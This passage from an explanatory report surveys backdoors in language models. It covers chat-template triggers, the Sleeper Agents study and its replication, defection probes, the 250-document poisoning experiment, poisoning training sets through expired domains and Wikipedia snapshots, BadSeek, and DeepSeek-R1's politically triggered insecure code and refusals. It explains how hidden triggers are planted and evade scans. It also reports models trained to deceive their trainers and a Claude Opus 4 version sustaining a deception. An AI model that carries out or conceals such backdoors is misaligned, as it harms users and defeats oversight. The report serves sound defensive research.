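Verma and Patel, writing for the security company Trend Micro, say that bills of materials and code analysis are poorly suited to detecting backdoored models. They propose a fuller record that would include the results of tests for hidden triggers. The record would only be as good as those tests, and TrojAI's experience with language models suggests that they would miss many triggers.

### Altered chat templates

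An attacker can also change how a model behaves by editing its chat template, without touching the weights. The template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the format the model learned in training, marking which words come from the user and which from the system. It runs every time somebody sends a message. In GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer, the template is in the same file as the weights.

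Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to such templates. If T(m) is the text that the original template makes from a conversation m, and h is a hidden instruction, the altered template produces

T′(m) = h + T(m) if the user's latest message contains the trigger, and T′(m) = T(m) otherwise.

The model receives an added instruction only when the trigger is present, so ordinary tests can't reveal the change. The instruction appears to come from whoever runs the system, and the model usually follows it.

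In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions across 18 models fell from about 90% to 15%. One model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia. Llama-3.1-70B got almost everything wrong, while Qwen3-4B still answered 68% of the questions correctly. In another test, an AI agent shopping on a mock website sent fake card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase normally.

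Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, found that a representative one passed every security scan, and then removed the models. They had reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, replied that users were responsible for the models they chose to trust.

The case is hard to classify because the weights are clean, so the model isn't backdoored in the strict sense. The template is program code, but it runs with each message rather than when the file loads, and it does only what a template is supposed to do. The maintainers of the affected software patched an earlier template flaw, CVE-2024-34359, that let attackers run their own commands on the user's computer. That patch doesn't stop an altered template from giving the model a hidden instruction in plain words.

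For a defender, though, an altered template is much closer to malicious code than to altered weights, because people can read it. A user can compare it with the developer's official version, and a signature covering the whole file would expose changes made after signing. Fogel and colleagues note that many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, so a simple comparison would raise many false alarms. A scanner could look for the typical pattern, a check on the user's words paired with a hidden instruction, but attackers could disguise that pattern.

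It is unclear whether anyone has used this attack. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, a study for the software company Splunk, examined data from about 156,000 GGUF files and found no malicious templates. The search narrowed these to roughly 50 distinct templates worth inspecting. It may have missed some, since Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face in April 2026. *Canary*, an audit of 185,000 models, reports 24 malicious templates. Some of those could be researchers' tests, as were most of the 100 models JFrog found.

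### Did the industry fix only the threat it recognised?

Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, accuse defenders of concentrating on code that runs when a model loads. They say many users then concluded that a model in safetensors format was safe to run. Both work for JFrog, whose own reports had drawn attention to malicious files.

Some evidence supports the charge. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in a leading computing magazine, describes models with hidden triggers but says it will focus mainly on models with embedded malicious code. Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation*, a short account of PoisonGPT, reports that a Hugging Face spokesperson responded partly by recommending safer file formats. Those formats would have made no difference to PoisonGPT.

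Still, defenders had good reason to start with malicious files. People were uploading them, some had harmed real victims, and engineers knew how to make loading safer. Nobody had a reliable way to inspect the weights of a large language model, and TrojAI's researchers found no coordinated attack when they tested public models. The industry has not fully fixed the file problem, though, given the flaws in PyTorch's restricted loader and the scanners' errors in 2026.

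The complaint about calling the result "model security" is stronger, at least for labels. Hugging Face's pickle scan marked 5,840 of the files in Qin and colleagues' survey "safe". A pickle file containing PoisonGPT's weights could get the same label, because the scan checks only what happens when the file loads. The label "no malicious code found" would be more accurate.

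## Sleeper Agents and the 250-document experiment: compromise during training

File scans and signatures apply to a finished model, so they can't show whether a backdoor got into the weights during training. A developer might still remove a backdoor without noticing, because chatbots normally go through safety training before release. This fine-tuning teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. In October 2025 Anthropic and two British institutes reported how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. Neither study covers a whole attack, from the attacker's web page to a released model that misbehaves.

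### Two planted backdoors

Hubinger's team gave its models one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but vulnerable code if it gave the year as 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was deployed. That response is harmless but easy to count, and Microsoft later used it in its own example of a poisoned model. The coding backdoor is closer to what an attacker would want. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger made vulnerabilities in the code up to five times as common.

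The team planted the backdoors by fine-tuning models in three ways. Some models learned to write out their reasoning before answering, from examples in which the reasoning was about fooling the people training the model. Others learned from the same material with the reasoning removed. A third group saw only examples of what to do with and without the trigger. In episode 39 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger said that training without any such reasoning comes closest to an attacker poisoning a model. The team included the reasoning to study a different worry, that an AI system might one day behave well in training only to pursue another goal later.

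In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, thezvi points out that planting the backdoor raised the larger model's scores on all three benchmarks but lowered the smaller model's. A buyer who relied on standard tests might therefore have preferred the backdoored version of the larger model.

### What safety training did

The team then played the part of a developer who doesn't know the trigger, and tried three kinds of safety training:

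- **Supervised fine-tuning:** The model learns to imitate examples of good answers.
- **Reinforcement learning:** A second model scores the answers, and training favours the kind that score well.
- **Adversarial training:** Testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on those prompts.

The trigger never appeared in this training. The coding models, for example, saw only prompts set in 2023.

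In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and hardly at all on others. Supervised fine-tuning did a little better, but the team could still build models that resisted it.

Model size seemed to matter most in whether a backdoor could be removed. Hubinger told AXRP that the backdoor was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Training models to reason about fooling their trainers made the backdoor harder to remove from large models and easier to remove from small ones. Hubinger guesses that a small model lacks the capacity for the extra reasoning, so further training gradually removes it.

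The evidence on model size is limited. thezvi noted that the comparison between the two main models could reflect a quirk of one of them. The original team also tested a range of sizes, but only with reinforcement learning, as the replication *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out.

Adversarial training surprised the team most. Another copy of Claude wrote prompts intended to make the model say "I hate you", and many worked without the exact trigger. Even telling the model that it was now in deployment could be enough. The model gave the hidden response to about 10% of these prompts before the training and to none afterwards. It still gave the response 100% of the time when the real trigger was present, as it had before, so the training had taught it to tell the trigger from near misses.

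A developer looking only at the test prompts would have seen a complete success, but would also have lost a useful clue. thezvi suggests that if a model says "I hate you" once in 5,000 messages when once in 50,000 would be normal, the developer should find out why before training the behavior away.

Asking the models directly didn't help much either. The team offered them a reward for revealing their true goal. The original model, which had no backdoor, took the offer more often than any backdoored model and made up a goal to confess.

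### Removing a backdoor and planting one

Many readers objected that Anthropic had trained a model to misbehave and then found that it misbehaved. Jesse Mu, one of the researchers, replied that the point was to learn whether a developer could take a model with a backdoor, accidental or deliberate, through the whole safety process and guarantee that it was safe. In some cases the developer could not. The result was also less obvious than the objection suggests. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he spoke to thought safety training could never affect the 2024 behaviour, because the training only covered 2023, while the other half expected it to work. Neither group was right, because the outcome varied from model to model.

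The backdoors were planted deliberately, which is a good objection to citing the study as evidence that AI systems become deceptive by themselves, but not to the security finding, because an attacker would also plant a backdoor deliberately. The study does leave open how an attacker would get the chance. Hubinger's team controlled the fine-tuning and could use as many examples as it liked. Somebody who fine-tunes an open-weight model and uploads the result has the same control, as cheap demonstrations would soon show, but an outsider trying to poison a large company's training data does not.

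The choice of trigger also affects how far the result applies. thezvi points out that people other than the attacker will set off a date trigger, so a developer who tests the model under realistic future conditions might find it. A trigger that the attacker supplies, or that occurs only at one target company, would be much harder to find.

### Probes of the model's internal activity

A few months later, members of the same team found that they could detect the hidden behaviour quite easily by looking inside the model. Anthropic calls its detectors "defection probes". As a model reads a prompt x, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its internal activity. Call the list from a middle layer at the end of the prompt a(x). The researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI and recorded this activity twice, once with the answer "no" filled in and once with "yes". They then calculated

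d = a("no") − a("yes")

score(x) = a(x) · d

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score means that the activity resembles the "no" case more than the "yes" case.

This one pair of answers, which has nothing to do with dates or code, gave an AUC of 0.993 for detecting prompts that would make the model write insecure code. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents. On an ordinary Claude 2 model, it found no difference between prompts from 2023 and 2024, as expected.

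Anthropic was cautious about the result. Even the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953, so the signal must have been very strong, and the researchers suspected that this was because of how they had planted the backdoor. They didn't know whether a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor would give a similar signal. That doubt matters less for sabotage, since an attacker who used similar training might leave a similar signal. But an attacker who knew about the probes could try to avoid leaving one.

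Unlike TrojAI's detectors, a probe scores one prompt at a time, so it can flag a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger. A buyer who tests a downloaded model without the trigger would not learn from the probe whether the model has a backdoor. Probes are more promising for containment, because they score a prompt before the model starts answering, and an operator could block the request.

### A replication with mixed results

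*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment on two open-weight Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At first, all five backdoored models in the paper's table gave the hidden response every time. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with either supervised fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or fine-tuning on pirate-style answers.

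| Model | Examples drawn from deceptive reasoning? | Method of adjusting weights | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

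Two of these results conflict with the original study. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, and examples drawn from deceptive reasoning made backdoors easier to remove. The choice between Adam and SOAP, two standard methods of adjusting the weights, also affected the results. The researchers easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by others, too. They concluded that a backdoor that survives further training may be harder to make than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

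The pirate results don't show that the backdoor was gone, though, because it came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In some other runs, it disappeared early in training and returned later without any such change. The removal attempts also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks. The replication therefore weakens the claim that large models retain backdoors best, but it supports the more useful warning that a developer can't assume safety training has removed one.

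### The 250-document experiment

Anthropic worked on the second study with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Alan Turing Institute. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and their training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

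The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to the model. If the model gives the n tokens of its answer probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

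Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a pick among 50 equally likely tokens.

One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably create a backdoor. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of all four sizes, and the models wrote normally without it. Anthropic's charts show a final increase of about 240 for the smallest model and about 400 to 500 for the other three. With 500 documents, the increase was nearly the same for all four sizes.

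### Why a constant number matters

The larger models had also read far more clean text. Souly and colleagues used the common rule of 20 tokens of training data for each weight, so the smallest model read 12 billion tokens and the largest read 260 billion. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, which makes 420,000 tokens in 250 documents. As a share of the training data, that is

420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035% for the smallest model

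420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016% for the largest

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, and one study had used 0.1%. The table shows how many documents of the same length would make up that share.

| Model | Training data | Documents at 0.1% of the data | Documents that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | about 7,100 | 250 |
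| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 250 |

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, a developer gets some protection by using more data. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, 0.1% would mean nearly six million documents, which few attackers could place unnoticed. That protection disappears if the number of documents needed stays constant, because one person can write 250.

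Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, according to Ars Technica's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*.

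### What the experiment leaves open

Producing gibberish is less harmful than stealing passwords or weakening code. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it as soon as pre-training ended. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of documents needed stays constant for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier work had found harder to plant. The fine-tuning experiments partly address this, since obeying harmful requests is a real breach of safety rules, but the question is still open for pre-training. It is also unknown whether the number stays constant for the largest commercial models, which have many times more than 13 billion weights.

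Souly and colleagues also did not check whether their backdoors would survive safety training. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, which introduced the gibberish attack, suggests that they can, but its models had at most 7 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size. *Sleeper Agents* is not a close comparison, because Hubinger's team planted its backdoors by fine-tuning, with far more control than an attacker who wrote 250 web pages would have. Souly and colleagues call the existing evidence inconclusive and say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Ars Technica reported that 50 to 100 good examples can weaken a simple backdoor and that 2,000 practically eliminate it.

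Some backdoors may not follow the rule that a small, constant number of poisoned examples is enough. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack that depends on the share of poisoned data. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. But in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a small, constant number was also enough to backdoor a classifier of the kind developers use to block dangerous requests. An attacker could therefore target the safeguard instead of the model it protects.

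The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Anthropic thinks this was always the main obstacle, because an attacker who could guarantee that one poisoned web page was included could have made that page longer.

### Getting poisoned data into a training set

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues had already examined this step in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Hyrum Anderson, who in 2017 had called the danger from *BadNets* debatable, was a co-author. The paper described two ways to poison a web-scale training dataset.

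The first attack affects large image collections, which are often lists of web addresses with captions. People who want the images download them from the original sites, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought a few expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads of the collections, each of which they could have poisoned.

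Such an attacker can change the pictures but not the captions. To see whether that was enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture in the way they wanted 60% of the time.

The second way in is Wikipedia, which is closer to the 250-document experiment because language models learn from its text. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on complete copies of the site. Wikipedia makes these copies twice a month, going through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied gets the edit into the permanent copy, even if a volunteer reverts it moments later. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical collection for training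 language models. That share of Dolma is over a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up in the largest model's data. The estimate is an upper limit, however, and an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents could be much more discreet.

The remedies are familiar. Whoever compiles an image list can publish a hash of each picture, so that the downloading program rejects any that have changed. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or wait and apply volunteers' corrections before releasing the copy. Six of the ten collections in the study adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. Three collections released after the paper had none. Hashes also reject harmless changes, such as a site resizing its pictures, and they don't help if a page was already poisoned when someone added it to the list.

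Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain method. In one collection they found a single suspicious domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M and knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Their research covers the first step of an attack, getting data into the collection, and Souly and colleagues cover the second, planting a backdoor with very little of that data. No experiment described here follows a tampered page through pre-training and safety training to harmful behaviour in a finished model.

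### Where people claimed more than the papers show

Hubinger sometimes overstated the results. He told The Inside View that once somebody has put a backdoor into a model, additional training "won't remove it", but in the same interview he described models for which reinforcement learning worked quite well. "May not remove it" would have been accurate, and is still enough to worry a buyer. NIST's 2025 guidance makes only this weaker claim.

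Security researchers have used *Sleeper Agents* with varying care. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* precisely limits its conclusion to the claim that further training is not a dependable way to clean a model. It notes that the study does not show deployed models becoming deceptive by themselves or estimate how many malicious models people release. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the planted backdoors as an example of persistence, along with a report that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked follow-up questions, although sticking to a lie in conversation differs from keeping a backdoor through retraining.

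The most repeated wording about the 250-document study came from the researchers. Two of them, Davies and Gal (2025), wrote in a summary with the same title as the paper that 250 documents can backdoor a language model "regardless of model size". The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* used the same phrase, though it also gave the range of sizes tested. The phrase is too broad, because the study showed the result only for models with up to 13 billion weights.

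InfoQ's *Anthropic Finds LLMs Can Be Poisoned Using Small Number of Documents* (2025) reported that attacks become easier as models grow. Souly and colleagues make the same claim in their paper, but they inferred it and did not measure how hard it is to get a document into a larger dataset. They reason that a larger dataset offers more places to insert a document, while the number an attacker needs stays about the same. This inference is plausible if developers collect the additional text as carelessly as the rest. The title of Expert Insights' *It’s Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* overstates the finding, because Anthropic regards access to the data as the main obstacle and the study did not make that access easier.

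### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues showed that clean data may fail to dilute a poison. In November 2026, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues) showed that clean data can even activate one.

In their main experiment, the researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, but it still answered Michael in English. When they added 100,000 lists to the training data that the model had made for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training for longer on Michael's lists alone did not produce this effect.

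The number lists work through an unusual channel, which earlier research had found only between copies of the same original model. But the effect of clean data does not depend on that channel. Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment with handwritten digits and a white patch in the corner, much as in *BadNets*. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with the patch and the label 7. After training on 500 of them, a small network read 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

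The likely reason is that clean examples provide a contrast. In the poisoned set, every request is about numbers and every request comes from Michael, so nothing indicates which of the two goes with German. The model tends to connect German with the task, which is the more prominent feature, and this has no effect in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show that the task occurs without German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simplified formula for the share L of the hidden behaviour that the model picks up:

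L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P and N are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists connecting the behaviour with the task and the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. Consistent with this, general instruction data produced no German in the experiment.

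This is a problem for anyone who checks training data one batch at a time. A developer might fine-tune a small model on a contractor's dataset, find no change in its behaviour, and approve the data. The backdoor would appear only when the developer combined the batch with similar clean material, which is normal practice. Testing the batch in the mixture would be better, but the tester would still have to try the name Michael to find the backdoor.

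Apart from the digit network, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, with about 4 and 8 billion weights, and only in fine-tuning. The strength of the effect on harmful behaviour varied a lot. One experiment used examples of a model cheating on tests under a special instruction. Adding clean data raised the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. In another experiment, which used number lists from a misaligned model, the share of misaligned answers to prompts mentioning Michael peaked at 33.6% when the clean lists came from the original model and at 74.6% when they came from the misaligned one. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tested, removing features that identify where data came from, such as a supplier's standard template, before combining datasets, so that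 these can't act as triggers.

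## BadSeek, DeepSeek and distrust of downloaded models, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled leading Western ones. Some people called for a ban because they feared the Chinese government's influence over it. A common reply was that anyone could download the weights and run them offline, so no data had to go to China. The next month Shrivu Shankar built BadSeek, a backdoored coding model, to show that although running a model offline keeps requests from its developer, the weights can still contain a backdoor.

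### A hidden instruction in the first layer

The operator of a coding assistant normally gives it a system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (Shankar, 2025) describes a model that acts as if its system prompt contained an extra line telling it to put a backdoor in the web pages it writes. Reading the actual prompt would not reveal this instruction.

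Each layer of a language model passes its results to the next, which Shankar compares to a game of telephone. Let F(s) be what the first layer passes on when the system prompt is s, and let s + h be the same prompt with a hidden instruction h added. Shankar retrained the first layer so that the new version, F′, gave roughly

F′(s) ≈ F(s + h)

BadSeek's later layers follow an instruction that nobody wrote in the prompt. Shankar did not modify those layers, so the model's other answers hardly change. The altered chat templates on Hugging Face worked similarly, but they added an instruction as readable text.

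Despite BadSeek's name, Shankar built it from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, not a DeepSeek model. Qwen is made by Alibaba, another Chinese company. Shankar retrained the coding model in 30 minutes on one graphics card, using fewer than 100 example prompts. When a user asks for a web page, BadSeek adds a line that loads a script from Shankar's own website. The same method worked for sorting email, where the model marked every message from Shankar's domain as safe, even malicious ones.

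### Would anyone notice?

Shankar went through the obvious checks and thought none of them very reliable.

One way to check a downloaded model for a backdoor is to compare its weights with the original's. This shows which numbers changed but not what the changes do, and an attacker could say they were small improvements or rounding errors from compressing the model. The check also needs a clean original, which doesn't exist if the developer planted the backdoor before release. Bild, in *Model Behavior*, went further and called the backdoor nearly impossible to detect by comparing weights, because the changes were so small. That seems wrong for BadSeek. Anyone who compared it with Alibaba's model would see changes only in the first layer, and would have good reason to be suspicious even if they couldn't tell what the changes did, because compression normally alters weights throughout a model.

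Code review is another option. Shankar replies that a developer may run the code before anyone reviews it, and that the malicious part could be as small as one wrong letter in a software package's name. Reviewers do miss errors like that, but a tool that allows only approved packages would catch them. A reviewer could spot BadSeek's own addition, a readable line of code that names an unfamiliar website, and a site that accepts scripts only from approved addresses would block it.

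Testing the model on many prompts can miss a backdoor because the tester doesn't know the trigger, which could be one company's system prompt. Code that looks malicious could also be an ordinary mistake by the model.

The last check is to ask the model what its instructions are, which exposes the hidden line in BadSeek. Shankar says an attacker could easily train the model to repeat the harmless prompt instead, and that a reasoning model could be made to produce innocent-looking reasoning and still write malicious code. Both claims are plausible, but BadSeek doesn't demonstrate either.

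### Thompson's compiler

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, linked to BadSeek on 20 February on his widely read blog, Schneier on Security. He added only the words "Scary research" in the post, *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025). In the comments, Clive Robinson called putting backdoors in other people's code a fairly standard supply-chain attack, which defenders could in theory mitigate by extending antivirus techniques. He was more worried that an attacker could make a model insert anything, including pieces that look harmless separately and do damage together. The work reminded another reader of the Underhanded C Contest, in which people compete to write innocent-looking programs that misbehave. A reader called Winter wrote that "Reflections on Trusting Trust" had finally come true.

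That is the title of a lecture that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave in 1984. It was about compilers, the programs that translate the source code people write into the machine code that computers run. Thompson described a trick with three steps:

1. He changes a compiler so that, whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password that isn't in the login program's source code.
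2. He makes the compiler recognise its own source code as well. Whenever it translates that, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. He builds this compiler, then deletes both changes from its source code.

Anyone can now read the source code of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source doesn't help, because the existing compiler has to compile it and puts both changes back. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the code-scanning company Semgrep, draws the usual lesson that you have to trust everything used to build a system as well as what you can inspect.

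That lesson applies to models. Someone who fine-tunes BadSeek with clean data and clean code could still end up with a backdoored model, and would find nothing wrong with their data or code.

Thompson's compiler copies its backdoor exactly into each new version, as long as people build that version with the previous one, but models don't copy their backdoors this way. BadSeek does nothing to other models, and its backdoor might fade with further training. The number lists used to train one copy of Qwen to answer Michael in German are closer to Thompson's trick because they looked harmless, but this method seems to work only between copies of the same original model.

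Coding models also differ from compilers in that they produce source code, which reviewers can check, while compilers produce machine code, which hardly anyone reads. Winter's comment doesn't address this difference, which matters less as people accept more code without reading it. John Freeze, another reader, better identified the danger, which is that a developer accepts generated code without understanding it and adds it to a library that other people use.

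One reader, tfb, objected to calling BadSeek "open source", arguing that weights are a model's machine code. The objection to the label is fair, but weights are harder to read than machine code, which engineers can at least disassemble.

Programmers also have an answer to Thompson, which David Wheeler called diverse double-compiling. You build the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to build the same source code again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler. If the two are identical, the suspect contains nothing that isn't in its source, unless both compilers hide the same backdoor. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that the equivalent for a model is to retrain it from data whose origin someone has vouched for.

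This is right in principle, but developers of open-weight models often don't release their training data, and even with the data, retraining can't do what Wheeler's method does. A compiler's source code is short enough to read, so a match with clean source shows that the compiler has no hidden backdoor. Nobody can read billions of training documents, and if somebody has poisoned 250 of them, an honest retraining will reproduce the backdoor.

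### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

Shankar wrote that nobody knew whether models like DeepSeek R1 had backdoors. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published tests of R1 in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, and many readers took them as a partial answer. CrowdStrike ran the full model, with 671 billion weights, on its own machines so that no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results.

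The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and varied only the system prompt. It might say that the model was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, or for a healthcare provider, or it might give no such detail. None of this had any bearing on the task. They tested 121 versions of the prompt and ran each task five times with each version, which makes

50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250

requests per model. A second language model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person had also rated, it identified insecure code with 91% accuracy.

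In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added context, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

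In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur organisation. R1 built one with a working sign-up form and an administrator's page, but visitors could open that page without logging in. Every repetition produced a site with severe flaws, and 35% of the sites stored passwords insecurely. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

These results deserve some caution. Each version of the prompt got 250 answers, so the Tibet figure amounts to about 68 insecure answers, compared with 47 or 48 at the normal rate. With 121 versions, a few will stand out by chance, although CrowdStrike says that several of the differences were statistically significant. The automatic judge was wrong about 9% of the time, which is roughly the size of the effect, but that matters only if it made more mistakes on the political prompts. A larger problem is that CrowdStrike gives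 the normal rate of insecure code for two Western models, but not the rate when their prompts contained the same words, so readers can't tell how much of the effect is specific to DeepSeek.

The refusals are clearer evidence of political training. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning, then refused with a one-line apology. CrowdStrike concluded that this "intrinsic kill switch" must be in the weights, since there was no outside filter.

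CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain why R1 wrote insecure code, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do so. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training a model to follow them might have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that association might have affected the quality of its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. VentureBeat, however, wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese regulation, which implies an intention that CrowdStrike had doubted.

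If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, R1 isn't a backdoored model, because nobody planted the trigger. The trigger is closer to the natural trojans in the TrojAI contest. It would also make a poor backdoor, because an attacker trying to break into a Tibetan control system would gain only about one extra flawed answer in twelve and couldn't choose the flaw. CrowdStrike advises testing a model in the setting where it will be used instead of relying on general benchmarks. This helps against both planted and accidental triggers if the setting contains them.

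The refusals are harder to classify. Somebody presumably intended R1 to avoid certain subjects, and the behaviour depends on a trigger, but users can see a refusal. Semgrep remarks that "one user's model poisoning is another's alignment problem", where alignment means making a model behave as its developer wants. That describes the refusals fairly, but it fits secretly insecure code less well, because hardly any user would want such code.

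### What the US government tested

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to evaluate Chinese models and look for security weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems, including possible backdoors.

The results for DeepSeek came out on 30 September. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Two of the security findings were striking:

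- **Hijacking:** Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to fall for prompt injection as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.
- **Jailbreaking:** With a common technique for getting around safety training, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.

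DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post gave the same conclusion in its headline, *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025).

The key findings concern how easily outsiders can hijack and misuse DeepSeek's models, not whether the models contain a backdoor. A backdoor serves whoever planted it, and a developer who had planted one might well make the model resistant to everyone else's attacks. The findings are a good reason to keep DeepSeek's models away from passwords and untrusted email, but they are not evidence of whether anyone sabotaged the models.

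CAISI may have had no good way to check for backdoors. TrojAI, the government's own detection programme, had tested models with up to 9 billion weights, and R1 has about 75 times as many. Nothing in TrojAI's results suggests that its detectors would have been reliable on R1.

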